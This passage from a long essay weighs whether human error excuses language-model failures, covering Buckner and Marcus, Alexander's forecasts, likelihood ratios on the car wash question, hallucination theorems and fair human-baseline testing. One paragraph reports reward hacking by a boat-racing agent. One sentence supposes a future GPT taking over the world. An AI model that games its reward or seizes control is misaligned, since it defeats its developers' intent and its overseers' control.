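Buckner replies that this counts human examples wrongly. An infant's ten minutes with a new toy would ordinarily count as one example, but human vision takes in roughly ten to twelve images a second, which makes 6,000 to 7,200 views of the toy from different angles. The brain replays memories during sleep and daydreaming, and can combine them into new ones. Recordings from sleeping rats show them exploring maze routes they never took while awake. Buckner estimates a total of tens of thousands of examples,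 which even a few replays would reach. He adds that people learn a new written character from one example only after years of practice with other characters.

The count is a useful correction, but thousands of views of one toy contain much less information than pictures of thousands of different objects. It also doesn't easily explain the Go result, because Lee would have had to replay each of his 50,000 games about 2,000 times to match AlphaGo's 100 million. Even so, a learner that needs more data can reach the same level as one that needs less, if there is enough to learn from.

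Buckner treats the other three complaints in the same way. Networks are brittle, in that tiny changes to a photograph of a panda can make one label it a gibbon. But he suggests that they may be responding to real patterns that people cannot see. Networks are also opaque, and when researchers generated the images that most strongly activate parts of a network, they got odd mixtures such as "pig-snails." But the same method gave equally strange images for neurons in a living monkey, and people often invent reasons for their own choices.

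The last complaint concerns reward hacking, in which a system collects its reward without doing the intended task. OpenAI's network for a boat-racing game circled endlessly to collect bonuses and never finished the race. Buckner compares it with players of the video game *Fallout 4* who have spent twelve hours building and dismantling statues because each one earned a little experience. Nobody concludes that these players misunderstood the game, because people who do this can usually also play properly, but the boat network had not shown that it could.

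Buckner leaves out language altogether and sets aside three questions he calls open: whether networks can combine known concepts in new ways as needed (compositionality), whether their skills transfer to radically different tasks, and whether they can tell causes from correlations. These questions include much of what Marcus cares about most. In April 2022 Marcus wrote of compositionality that there would be "No AGI without it." Someone could therefore accept all four of Buckner's rebuttals and still agree with Marcus.

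### Does the reply change the subject?

Marcus thinks talk of human error misses the point. People are bad at arithmetic, he notes in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift*, but nobody should be able to claim AGI by building a machine that gets sums wrong. He considers Luria's interviews relevant only if the goal is to copy people exactly.

Defenders answer that their claim is about what errors prove. Buckner allows that there may be good reasons to demand more of machines than of people, but says his subject is fair comparison. Alexander made the point as satire in Astral Codex Ten's *What Is Man, That Thou Art Mindful Of Him* (2025), in which God defends humanity on a podcast against Iblis, the devil of Islamic tradition. Iblis poses a series of trick questions that people get wrong, including one about two things that both weigh a pound, and concludes that "Scaling chimpanzee brains has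 failed." People plainly do reason, so this way of arguing can reach a false conclusion.

Marcus's complaint does not exempt his own argument from comparison with people. He infers from GPT-3's mistakes that it lacks a model of the world, so it matters whether people who have such a model make the same mistakes.

Marcus had a better objection to how Alexander stated his view. Alexander had written that Marcus took the failures to "prove" that purely statistical AI was a dead end, and Marcus answered that he had claimed only evidence. *Gary Marcus*, an archive of passages from Alexander's blog, shows that Alexander changed the wording. The exchange exposes the weakness that the reply about human error has had since Turing. Even if the reply shows that an argument falls short of proof, the argument may still carry weight.

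Alexander's second argument does not depend on a comparison with people. A future GPT that took over the world would still have done so even if alien archaeologists later decided that it had only been matching patterns from the lives of Alexander the Great and Caesar.

### Alexander's five forecasts

Alexander ended his 2022 post with five forecasts. The first two have a deadline, while the other three depend on when AGI arrives. Marcus gave his own odds on the last two and accepted them as bets.

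| Forecast | Alexander | Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030, a deep-learning language model is significantly better than the best of 2022, by Marcus's admission | 97% | Broadly agreed |
| Before 2030, such a model makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, for example by beating a ten-year-old | 66% | No odds |
| The first system most people accept as AGI descends from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | No odds |
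| It also does so without a paradigm shift toward symbolic systems that people deliberately add | 66% | 20% |
| It needs no further paradigm shift at all | 40% | 10% |

As of December 2026, the first forecast has come true on any ordinary reading. GPT-4 alone was enough to fulfill it, and the best current models are far more capable than GPT-4.

The second has probably also come true. It requires only one model to succeed, and five models got the car wash question right every time. The best models also answer nearly all of the easy questions that Kelly and colleagues collected. However, no one appears to have published a direct comparison with ten-year-olds, and people could disagree about whether a model that still gets a question wrong on some repeated tries makes "few or no embarrassing errors".

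The third is open because people disagree about whether AGI has arrived and what would count as AGI. When commenters on Astral Codex Ten discussed a bet on AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge work, they could not settle whether to count individual jobs or types of job. The leading language models all descend from the deep learning behind GPT-3, so the forecast looks good. Marcus complained in 2022 that "descendant" was too loose, since both sides could claim victory if AGI turned out to be half language model and half symbolic system.

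The fourth may have the same problem. Marcus said he would count making language models one component of a larger system that stores and retrieves explicit statements as a paradigm shift. Many products now connect models to databases and programming tools, and he could call this a step toward his hybrid. Alexander could answer that the model still performs most of each task.

The fifth bet is the one Alexander looks most likely to lose, partly because of his later writing. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published in Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, he listed the landmark discoveries that led to modern language models. The two from the 2020s are reinforcement learning from human feedback, in 2022, and chain of thought, in 2024. The first was already part of the GPT-3 he tested in 2022, so it hardly counts as a further shift. Chain-of-thought reasoning became prominent after the forecast and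 changed how developers train models and how models reach their answers. If it counts as a paradigm shift and AGI depends on it, Alexander will lose the bet, which he gave only a 40 percent chance of winning.

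## When a shared error weakens the inference to a limit

Marcus and Alexander often argued about different parts of the same inference. In full, the inference from a mistake to a ceiling has three steps:

1. The model failed a task.
2. So it lacks the ability that the task requires.
3. So no later system of the same design can have that ability.

If people who have an ability often fail a task, a model's failure on the same task is weak evidence that it lacks the ability. Human error rates are hardly relevant, though, to whether a missing ability is a limit that later models can't overcome. Most four-year-olds cannot do long division, but that doesn't mean people never will. Judging what later models could do requires knowing how errors change from one model to the next and what causes them.

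If people make a certain kind of mistake, then making it does not by itself prevent a system from having the full range of human abilities, since people have those abilities anyway. This does not show whether a neural network will ever reach them.

### What one wrong answer about a car wash shows

Statisticians express the strength of evidence as a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. For a failed task, the ratio is:

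P(fail | lacks the ability) / P(fail | has the ability)

P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given that the system." Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives the new odds. The human baseline estimates the denominator, because people presumably have the ability and their error rate shows how often someone with it still fails.

On the car wash question, 28.5 percent of the people in Wunderlich's survey chose walking. Nobody has measured how often a system would choose walking if it could not work out that the car has to be there. It would probably go by the short distance, so suppose it chooses walking 95 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95 divided by 0.285, or about 3.3. Someone who began with even odds that a model lacks this ability should raise that probability to 77 percent after seeing it choose walking. If only 1 percent of people had chosen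 walking, the ratio would be 95 and the probability would be 99 percent.

Other baselines fall between these two. Kelly and colleagues had people answer easy questions at their own pace with pen and paper. On the questions the researchers kept, 9.2 percent of answers were wrong, and a reviewer attributed every error to the person rather than to an ambiguous question. The table applies the 95 percent assumption to that rate and to the rate Li and colleagues found for everyday choices with a hidden requirement. Kelly and colleagues also used the ratings to select their questions, so both rates are probably too low.

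| Human baseline | People who fail | Likelihood ratio | Chance the ability is missing, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wunderlich's survey | 28.5% | 3.3 | 77% |
| Kelly and colleagues | 9.2% | 10 | 91% |
| Li and colleagues | 3.5% | 27 | 96% |
| Hypothetical | 1% | 95 | 99% |

The result also depends on the starting odds and on the assumption that a system without the ability fails 95 percent of the time. One failure would raise an initial 10 percent estimate that the ability is missing to only 27 percent, and an initial 90 percent estimate to 97 percent. If a system without the ability guessed, it would fail half the time, and the ratio would fall to 1.75.

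The calculation also assumes that someone chose the question before seeing how models would answer it, but people share questions like the car wash one because models fail them. Suppose a model has an ability and fails only 1 percent of the questions that call for it. If people try 200 such questions, there is an 87 percent chance that they find at least one failure. They would almost certainly find one if the model lacked the ability, so finding one has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.15. This is a good reason to give little weight to a single screenshot, whatever the human error rate.

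### Ten wrong answers in a row

A repeated failure seems to be much stronger evidence of a limit than a single one, and 33 of the 53 models chose walking in all ten of their later runs. The strength of that evidence depends on whether people who have the ability also repeat their errors.

If the tries are independent, their ratios multiply. Ten failures at about 3.3 each then give a combined ratio of about 170,000, which is enough to overturn almost anyone's starting odds. But if whoever fails once always fails, the last nine failures add no information and the ratio stays at about 3.3.

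The truth is probably between the two, but even a small share of people who always make the error would greatly lower the ratio. If just 1 percent of people who have the ability would choose walking every time, the ratio for ten failures cannot exceed 100. The survey asked each person only once, so its data can't be used to estimate this percentage. Experiments on other reasoning problems suggest that people often repeat their errors.

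Right answers are also evidence, because under the same assumptions a model with the ability is about 14 times as likely to choose driving on a given try as one without it. GLM-4.7, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, got the question wrong on its single run and then right in six of ten. Wunderlich concluded that the capability is "clearly in the weights" (the network's parameters). But coin flips would produce at least six right answers out of ten 38 percent of the time, so the score alone does not justify "clearly." The written reasons are more helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in only four of ten runs, but the reason given in its right answers was that the car needs to be at the car wash.

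### Problems with the survey

The survey's forced choice makes careless answers hard to detect. Rapidata reaches people inside apps, where many presumably want to get back to what they were doing, and it gave them no reason to think hard. If 57 percent of them had pressed a button at random and everyone else had answered correctly, the error rate would have been the same 28.5 percent. In that case, nobody who considered the question would have got it wrong, and a model's failure would be much stronger evidence of a fundamental limit.

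The question is also slightly ambiguous. Someone might walk over to book an appointment or check the prices, and some people wash their cars by hand. A respondent who had such a visit in mind did not make a mistake, so the survey, which did not ask people for their reasons, may overstate human error. The ambiguity is a weaker excuse for the models, because their written reasons were mostly about fuel, time and exercise.

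The inference from a failure to a limit depends on how often models that have the ability still fail. Nobody can measure that rate directly without first settling which models have the ability. Human error rates are a substitute, and even a perfect survey of them would measure a different population. People get bored and press the nearest button, which a model does not do, but a model may have weaknesses that people lack.

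### Testing for the ability directly

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by changing the prompt and seeing whether the failure goes away. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose walking in all ten of Wunderlich's runs. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), the model's accuracy rose from 0 to 85 percent when a prompt made it state the task before choosing.

*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes a follow-up with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the structured prompt alone, the model correctly recommended driving in all 100 trials, and each time it mentioned that the car has to be there. With the same instructions inside two longer prompts, it was right in 0 of 20 trials for one and 6 of 20 for the other. In one of those sets, seven answers mentioned that the car has to be there, but only two of them recommended driving.

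These results are strong evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 had the ability. They also show why it is a mistake to treat ten failures as independent, since all ten came from the same prompt and probably had the same cause.

A prompt can also produce right answers by making a model favor the more demanding option in every case. Li and colleagues used their paired scenarios to test three general-purpose prompts on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations produced a reliable improvement, which was small. The structured prompt probably did more than make the model favor driving, since every answer gave the reason for driving, but nobody has tested it on a scenario in which someone only wants to buy a gift card.

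Wu and colleagues took cases where four models had noticed an obstacle but complied anyway, and retested the models without the surrounding task. Each model corrected itself more than 90 percent of the time. This result is less impressive because the models had already noticed the problem the first time. The test does not cover the many cases in which a model never mentioned the obstacle, where a missing ability is most plausible.

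Having an ability may also be a matter of degree. Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 meters to 100 kilometers and measured how strongly seven models preferred walking, then did the same for a trip to a coffee shop. The preference faded with distance in much the same way for both trips. The need to bring the car lowered it by a roughly constant amount, but in six models this was too little to outweigh a short distance, and they switched to driving somewhere between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. The seventh chose driving mainly because it had little preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 meters away.

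So the requirement did affect the answers, but too weakly. Neither "has the ability" nor "lacks the ability" describes this well, and a calculation that allows only those two possibilities leaves out this case.

### How later models answer

Later models are better evidence than people of whether a missing ability reflects a fundamental limit. Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, an undated poll, put the question to 35 models available by about the middle of 2026. Of these, 22 chose walking and 12 chose driving. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 chose walking, although the older Opus 4.6 chose driving. Grok 4, which had been right in all ten of the February runs, now chose walking.

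Newer models did better. In another Opper poll, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 all chose driving, as did Claude Fable 5 in a separate one. Each model answered only once, so these polls don't measure consistency. Wording still mattered in at least one case. GPT-5.4 chose walking in the large poll but answered correctly when Opper offered "take my car" as the alternative. No one appears to have published results for the newest models.

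The question's fame makes these successes hard to interpret. Danilevsky said in IBM's article that the question would no longer fool models because it was on Reddit and had "been learned." The 22 models that chose walking show that her claim was premature, but some models clearly do recognize the question. Perplexity's Sonar Pro identified it to Opper as a benchmark called the "car wash test." Less famous versions are still difficult. In July 2026, Li and colleagues asked ten models whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car, and on average they chose driving only 46 percent of the time.

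The February results are cleaner evidence against a fundamental limit because Wunderlich published them four days after the original post, too soon for developers to have trained the models on it. Five models answered correctly every time, and at least Claude Opus 4.6 and the two Gemini 3 models explained why their answer was correct. Language models may still be unreliable on such questions, but deep learning can produce a system that answers this one.

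### Theorems that every model must hallucinate

Some arguments for a ceiling start from a mathematical proof rather than an observed failure. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) and several later papers prove that every language model must give some false answers, whatever its size or training. Such an argument can be valid and still prove too much, meaning that the same reasoning leads to conclusions its proponents would reject. One way to check is to ask whether its premises also apply to people.

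The proof uses diagonalization, starting with a numbered list of models and a numbered list of questions. It defines the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on, so every model on the list gets at least one question wrong. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the construction so that each model is wrong on infinitely many questions, and concludes that models free of hallucination are "mathematically impossible." Adding a second model to correct the first does not help, because the proof applies to the second model too.

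The correct answers in this proof are artificial, since they are chosen only to contradict the models. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) considers more natural questions, such as whether a given computer program will eventually stop. Any computable system (one whose answers a computer could in principle work out) will sometimes be wrong if it must answer every such question yes or no, much as in Turing's similar result about computers.

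None of this depends on how neural networks work. As Imamura notes, the system could be neural, symbolic, statistical, rule-based or a hybrid, so the result also applies to the hybrids that Marcus recommends. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* describes hallucination as inevitable for "any learning system" that works in open-ended domains. If a computer could in principle reproduce a person's answers, the theorems apply to people too. People would then share the limit, which has not stopped them from doing science or medicine, so the theorems could not show that language models will fall short of people.

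If a skeptic exempted people from the theorem about hallucination by claiming that human thought does something no computer can do, that claim alone would separate people from models, and the theorem would add nothing to the argument.

A model can escape the theorem by saying "I don't know," but if it never answers wrongly, it will sometimes say this when an answer exists. Imamura considers a standard mathematical theory in which some statements have a proof, some have a disproof, and some have neither. A program could search through all possible proofs one by one and answer when it finds a proof or a disproof, but it would search forever on a statement with neither. A system that always has to respond must therefore give up at some point, and whatever rule it uses to decide when, it will either give a wrong answer or give up on some statement that has a proof or a disproof. Mathematicians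 also leave open some statements that later turn out to have proofs.

The theorems also don't measure how often the errors happen. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that the probability of a hallucination can be brought arbitrarily close to zero, given enough good training data and a suitable algorithm. The model can still be wrong on infinitely many inputs. If a user picks question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, and so on, the infinitely many questions after the twentieth together come up less than once in a million tries, so a model could get all of them wrong and the user would probably never notice.

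Like the result it answers, this one is theoretical. Suzuki and colleagues assume nothing about the structure of language, so their result could require an astronomically large amount of data. But the result does show that the inevitability theorems cannot explain everyday hallucinations, and *Hallucination is Inevitable* itself states that it does not account for hallucinations on problems within a model's computational reach. The color of a beer label is well within that reach, so when a model gets it wrong, the cause is in the training data or the method, which developers can change.

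### Gödel's theorem and the human mind

The best-known attempt to exempt people comes from the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who published it in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose, who developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). It is a more ambitious relative of the mathematical objection that Turing had answered in 1950. In outline, it goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a computer program can prove exactly the same statements of arithmetic as a human mathematician.
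2. If the program is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, Gödel's method produces a true statement that the program cannot prove.
3. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the statement is true.
4. So the mathematician can establish something that the program cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

Since this works for any program, Lucas and Penrose conclude that no program can match the human mind.

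Most logicians reject the claim that the mathematician can see that the statement is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that the statement is true *if* the program is consistent, and the program can prove that much as well. To conclude that the statement is true, the mathematician would have to know that the program is consistent. A program that matched a human mathematician would be extremely complicated, and perhaps nobody could tell whether it was consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared.

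A similar trick works on people, as with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, but everyone else can see that it is true. Nobody concludes that Lucas has an inferior mind. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley used an example of this kind to reply to him in 1962.

People also contradict themselves, so it is not obvious that a consistent program could describe them. Lucas answered that human inconsistencies are like malfunctions, because people correct them once they notice. He was judging people by their competence rather than their performance, and a defender of language models can ask that models be judged the same way. A model that contradicts itself is also not the consistent prover in Gödel's theorem, and the theorem does not prevent it from following Gödel's reasoning in ordinary prose, as a mathematician does.

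If the argument succeeded, it would rule out every computer, including one that ran Marcus's hybrid of neural and symbolic parts. It would therefore support the strongest meaning of "fundamental," that no machine could overcome the limit. But it would not explain any item on his lists, because counting trophies and knowing that juice is safe to drink don't require anything beyond computation.

### What a shared error leaves open

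The human-error reply can weaken the evidence that a model lacks an ability, but it cannot show that the model has it. If people failed the car wash question 95 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and a model's failure should not change anyone's opinion. A program that answered "walk" to every question would make the same mistake as 28.5 percent of people without understanding cars. To show that a model has the ability, a defender needs successes that are hard to explain without it, such as right answers that change when the requirement is removed.

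A shared mistake also doesn't show a shared cause. A person may tap "walk" to get back to a game, while a model may choose it because it gives too much weight to the short distance. Researchers could test for a common cause by giving people the distances that Li and colleagues gave to models. If people also switched to driving as the distance grew, that would suggest a short distance misleads them in a similar way. If their errors stayed the same at every distance but disappeared when they had more time or a reason to care, carelessness would be a better explanation. No one appears to have run this experiment.

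People and models may also share a limit. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion from his theorem than Lucas later did. He argued that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve. If the second is true, people fail those problems too, but their failure doesn't show that a machine could solve them.

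## Measuring human error under comparable conditions

The likelihood ratio for a failed task depends on how often people fail it, and that rate can change a great deal with the details of the test. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave people and 20 models the same 960 questions about pictures. When people saw each picture for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, 13 of the models outscored them. On the same questions, only six of the 20 did when people read the question first and looked at the picture for as long as they liked.

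Raw scores can mislead in either direction. Rushing people raises their error rate and makes a model's failures look more excusable than they are. Giving people help that the model doesn't get lowers their error rate and makes the model's failures look worse than they are, so a difference in preparation can be mistaken for a missing ability.

### Firestone's species-fair comparisons

In his 2020 article *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone takes his standard from research on infants and animals. Babies drop their favorite toys, which could suggest that they don't understand gravity, but they may simply have poor control of their hands. Psychologists got around this by showing them puppet shows, and the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support. A comparison is "species-fair" if it keeps constraints like these from deciding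 who succeeds. Firestone sets out three requirements, drawn mostly from experiments on image recognition, though he doesn't expect every study to meet all of them.

One way to make the comparison fairer is to put human limits on machines. A network receives the exact value of every pixel, while people look through a screen and an eye that both lose detail. This difference matters when tiny changes to a photograph fool a network, as with Buckner's panda, which many researchers took as evidence that networks process images very differently from people. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the retina in front of several networks and searched for changes that still fooled them. To make the networks call a cat a dog, the researchers had to add features that looked doglike to people too, and people who saw the picture briefly also called it a dog.

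Researchers can also do the reverse and test people under a machine's constraints. Some networks confidently label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle," which is less absurd given that they have to pick from a fixed list of labels. Zhou and Firestone showed people such patterns with a few labels from the same list, and people agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.

A fair test sometimes also needs different materials for humans and networks. Ullman and colleagues chose small patches of photographs by testing which ones let people recognize an object. People's accuracy dropped abruptly when these patches shrank a little further, while networks' accuracy declined gradually. The researchers inferred that human recognition is a fundamentally different process. But when Funke and colleagues chose patches by testing a network instead, the network's accuracy dropped just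 as abruptly.

All three experiments made machines look more like people, but a fair test can also confirm a difference. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all nine stayed at or near chance. On one version of the problem, people needed six examples, while the best network had learned nothing useful after a million. Human limits cannot explain this gap, because people did better, and people and networks chose between the same two answers. Even ducklings can learn a similar task. Firestone compares these networks with Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee who never mastered the grammar of sign language even though signing removed the need for a human voice.

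He limits the conclusion to the networks that Kim and colleagues tested, and mentions that a different design could solve the problem by inefficient brute force. So even if a fair test finds a real inability, it may be a limit of one kind of network and not of deep learning in general.

### People and language models on nested sentences

In the sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red," the verb "holds" goes with "man" and "are" goes with "keys." A reader must track both nouns at once because one clause sits inside another. Many linguists consider such nesting a hallmark of human language, so a system that cannot handle it would lack something important.

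Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, tested 61 psychology students in Milan on Italian sentences like this one. They compared the students with a recurrent network, an older design that processes one word at a time. The inner verb was hardest when one subject was singular and the other plural. On those verbs, the network did worse than chance. The students did better than chance, but only just, since guessing would produce a result that good about 3 percent of the time.

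In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) then tested four sizes of GPT-2, a transformer, on English sentences. Without the words "near the cabinet," its error rate on the inner verb was close to zero. With those words, its accuracy fell below chance when the first and third nouns were plural and the second was singular. The researchers concluded that transformers share the older networks' weakness with nested structures.

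Andrew Lampinen objected that the students and GPT-2 were tested under different conditions. Each student judged 540 sentences over two sessions, with instructions and 40 practice sentences at the start of each session. After every answer, the students were shown whether they were right. GPT-2 received no instructions, examples or feedback. The researchers gave it the beginning of each sentence and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to the correct verb form than to the incorrect one.

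Lampinen repeated the test on Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind, and put a few example sentences in the prompt. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reports that with two examples, the version with 7 billion parameters did at least as well as people, and better on some of the more complex sentences. The version with 70 billion parameters did better than people on almost every nested structure. Both improved significantly with eight examples. Millière and Rathkopf add that the models still did well on sentences with deeper nesting than anyone had tested on people.

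Chinchilla is larger than GPT-2, so the examples may not account for the whole reversal, but the gain from two examples to eight shows that they helped. The test conditions also differed. The students read Italian and looked for mistakes, while the models read English and chose between verb forms. The students saw each word for a quarter of a second and could not look back, whereas a transformer has the whole sentence available. Lappin cites Oh and Linzen's argument that this access to earlier words is why current models outperform people on most linguistic tasks. Given these differences, Chinchilla's higher score is good evidence that transformers can handle nested sentences, but not that Chinchilla is better at grammar than the students.

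### Two biases in judging language models

Millière and Rathkopf use this case to illustrate a bias they call auxiliary oversight, the tendency to assume that a failure always reveals a missing ability. They identify three kinds of auxiliary factor that can make a language model fail at something it can do.

Auxiliary task demands are extra skills that a test happens to require. For example, a researcher can ask a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence and have it reply "1" or "2." Hu and Frank compared this method with checking which sentence the model gives a higher probability, and the probability check often gave better results. Answering questions about grammar is a separate skill from following it, even for many fluent speakers.

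Computational bottlenecks limit how much processing a model can do before it answers. Huginn-0125, an experimental model, can repeat its internal processing a variable number of times. In one test, it had to fill in what was too big when someone putting glow sticks in mason jars needed larger jars. After a few repetitions it favored "jars," and after more it favored "glow sticks."

In mechanistic interference, a network has a working method but something else in the network disrupts it. Researchers found this in small transformers they trained on modular addition, or clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 is 2. A network would develop a general method but still do badly on new problems because the answers it had memorized for its training problems interfered. Its results improved once further training removed those answers.

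The other bias, mechanistic chauvinism, is the assumption that a model lacks real competence if it doesn't solve a problem the way people do. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a model that adds by an unfamiliar procedure. If the procedure works for any numbers, the model can add, but a model that looks up memorized sums cannot, because it would fail on a new one. This is a fair objection to part of Quattrociocchi and colleagues' argument from their seven differences. A skeptic can answer it by predicting which problems the unfamiliar method will get wrong.

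### When an auxiliary factor becomes an excuse

Millière and Rathkopf require an auxiliary factor to be conceptually separate from the ability being tested. Whether it is separate depends on how researchers define the ability, and someone defending a model can always narrow the definition. In the dispute over scrambled alphabets, for example, the models' defenders excluded counting from analogical reasoning. Any one exclusion may be reasonable, but after enough of them the definition would cover only the problems that models already solve.

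Computing time raises a similar problem. If the ideal conditions for judging competence include unlimited time, even a program that merely tries every possible proof in turn would count as competent to prove anything that has a proof. A claim that a model can do something given more time should therefore specify how much time.

Millière and Rathkopf also ask whether the failure comes from the same parts of the system that explain its successes, a test that doesn't depend on definitions alone. They think the most direct way to find out is to look inside the network. Lakretz and colleagues had done so with recurrent networks. In an English network with 1,300 units, disabling one unit pushed accuracy at matching distant verbs to singular subjects toward chance, and disabling another did the same for plural subjects. Italian networks relied on similarly few units, which could track only one subject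 at a time. The researchers therefore predicted that a network would fail when a second long-distance match was nested inside the first, and it did.

This is much better evidence of an inability than a low score is, because the mechanism behind the network's successes also explains its failure. Lakretz and colleagues had no comparable evidence about GPT-2, and they acknowledged that researchers understood little about how transformers handle grammar. Lampinen overturned their conclusion about transformers.

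Even so, a defender could call the network's problem a shortage of memory, which psychologists treat as an auxiliary factor in people. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that the difference may be one of degree, with networks failing at two simultaneous long-distance matches and people at three. One way to test this is to provide more memory. A person who can study a sentence on paper can probably work out a third level, but the trained network could not use a notepad. If extra working space removes one failure but not the other, it is reasonable to describe the two differently.

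Researchers also need to check that the help they provide doesn't give away the answer. In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024), researchers gave four OpenAI models exactly the prompt that people had seen in a grammar test. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people, while the two older models stayed near chance. The prompt alone was evidently not enough to produce right answers, and its wording could no longer explain the older models' failures.

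Evidence from inside a network can mislead too. Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers sometimes find information in a network that contributes little to the network's behavior. If a model gives the wrong answer and a defender finds the right one inside it, the defender still has to show that the model can use it.

### How people, time, tools and incentives change the baseline

Whether a model is above or below "human level" can depend on which people are tested. *Quantum-Audit* (2026) gave researchers and practitioners in quantum computing 30 questions about their field. The average score was 57.2 percent for all participants and 74.6 percent for the experts among them. A model that scored 65 percent would be above the overall average but below the expert average. Members of the public would presumably score lower than both groups.

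The human-error reply requires a comparison with people who have the ability in question. Mistakes by participants who never learned quantum computing don't show how often a competent person fails, and including them makes the model's failures look too excusable. Young children, such as the five-year-old whom Alexander tested, present the same problem. *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026) used a more suitable group, 300 medical students who had all completed their training in psychiatry. They still knew less than practicing psychiatrists, so their error rate is a baseline for students.

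Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, want to compare models with the whole world's population. Since nobody can test everyone, they use a language model to estimate the world's results from those of a known group, such as students who took an international school test. When they checked this method on groups with known scores, their best estimates were close to the real results. Using a language model to help set the standard for language models is still a little awkward, and a world average would be the wrong baseline for any skill that most people never learn.

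Teams make fewer errors than individuals if their members can correct each other. Suppose three people answer a question by majority vote, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of being wrong. The majority will be wrong about 10 percent of the time. Real teams gain less when their members make the same mistakes.

The time people are given also affects their accuracy. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, unlimited viewing raised accuracy by 8.8 percentage points over a glimpse. Seeing the question in advance added another 5.2 points with unlimited viewing, but only 1.8 points with a glimpse. On one set of questions, accuracy differed by 24 points between the best and worst conditions. For *Soohak* (2026), a collection of research-level mathematics problems, participants had four and a half hours for a set of 79, so anyone who attempted them all had an average of less than three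 and a half minutes per problem, far less than mathematicians spend on problems in their own research.

Participants in *Soohak* could use programming tools and search the internet, but the people Kang and colleagues tested could not zoom in on images. This probably explains their poor results on V*, a set of questions about small details in large images. The benchmark's creators had reported human accuracy of 98.95 percent, while Kang and colleagues measured 60.6 percent in their easiest condition, with two possible answers to each question. The 39 percent error rate is a weak excuse for a model's errors because it probably reflects mostly the size of the screen.

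Incentives are harder to assess because these studies did not vary them. *Soohak* paid its participants $340, while the students in Milan got course credit. *GAIN* (2026), a test of workplace decisions, gave crowd workers the same instructions as the models and included dummy questions that told them which answer to pick. These questions catch people who aren't reading, but not people who read and then give the first answer that comes to mind. That kind of answering is a serious worry in the car wash survey.

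Researchers can also change the baseline by choosing which questions to keep. Kelly and colleagues' raters got 19.7 percent of the candidate questions wrong, about twice their error rate on the questions the researchers kept.

### How often researchers report these details

Kang and colleagues also reviewed the reports that introduced 101 benchmarks for questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants, so at most 21 gave both. Only one report mentioned a time limit for its human participants, and only one gave the screen resolution. Some of the studies may have been careful, but readers cannot tell which from the reports.

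A 2025 review by Wei and colleagues, cited by Romero and colleagues, found similar problems: small or convenience samples, different test questions for people and models, and no estimates of uncertainty. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) describes a claim that a program had surpassed people at classifying images, although the program had been compared with only one person.

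Even a study with many participants may collect few answers to each question. The psychiatry study had six per question, *GAIN* had seven, and Kang and colleagues had a median of six for each question under each viewing condition. That is enough for a good average over hundreds of questions, but it gives little information about any single one. If 10 percent of people would get a question wrong, there is a 53 percent chance that six people will all get it right. A study would need 29 people per question to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one mistake. With small samples, an error that one person in ten makes can therefore look like one "no human would make".

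Reporting standards could help readers compare human and model error. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of models' abilities in chemistry and biology, developers who use a human baseline would state how many people took part, how they were recruited, what qualifications they had and how much time they were given. Developers would also describe any important differences between the human test and the model's. Developers without a human baseline would explain why.

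### Checking a claim that "humans fail this too"

A reader who comes across this claim can ask:

- Did people and the model answer the same questions, with the same wording and answer options?
- Did both get comparable instructions, examples and feedback?
- Did the people have the ability in question, and how many of them answered each question?
- How much time did they have, what tools could they use, and did they have a reason to try?
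- Did anyone select the questions because people or models had failed them?
- Do the human errors disappear when people get more time or a clearer question, and do the model's errors disappear with similar help?
- If someone blames an auxiliary factor, what result would show that the ability is missing after all?

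## Confabulation in people and in models

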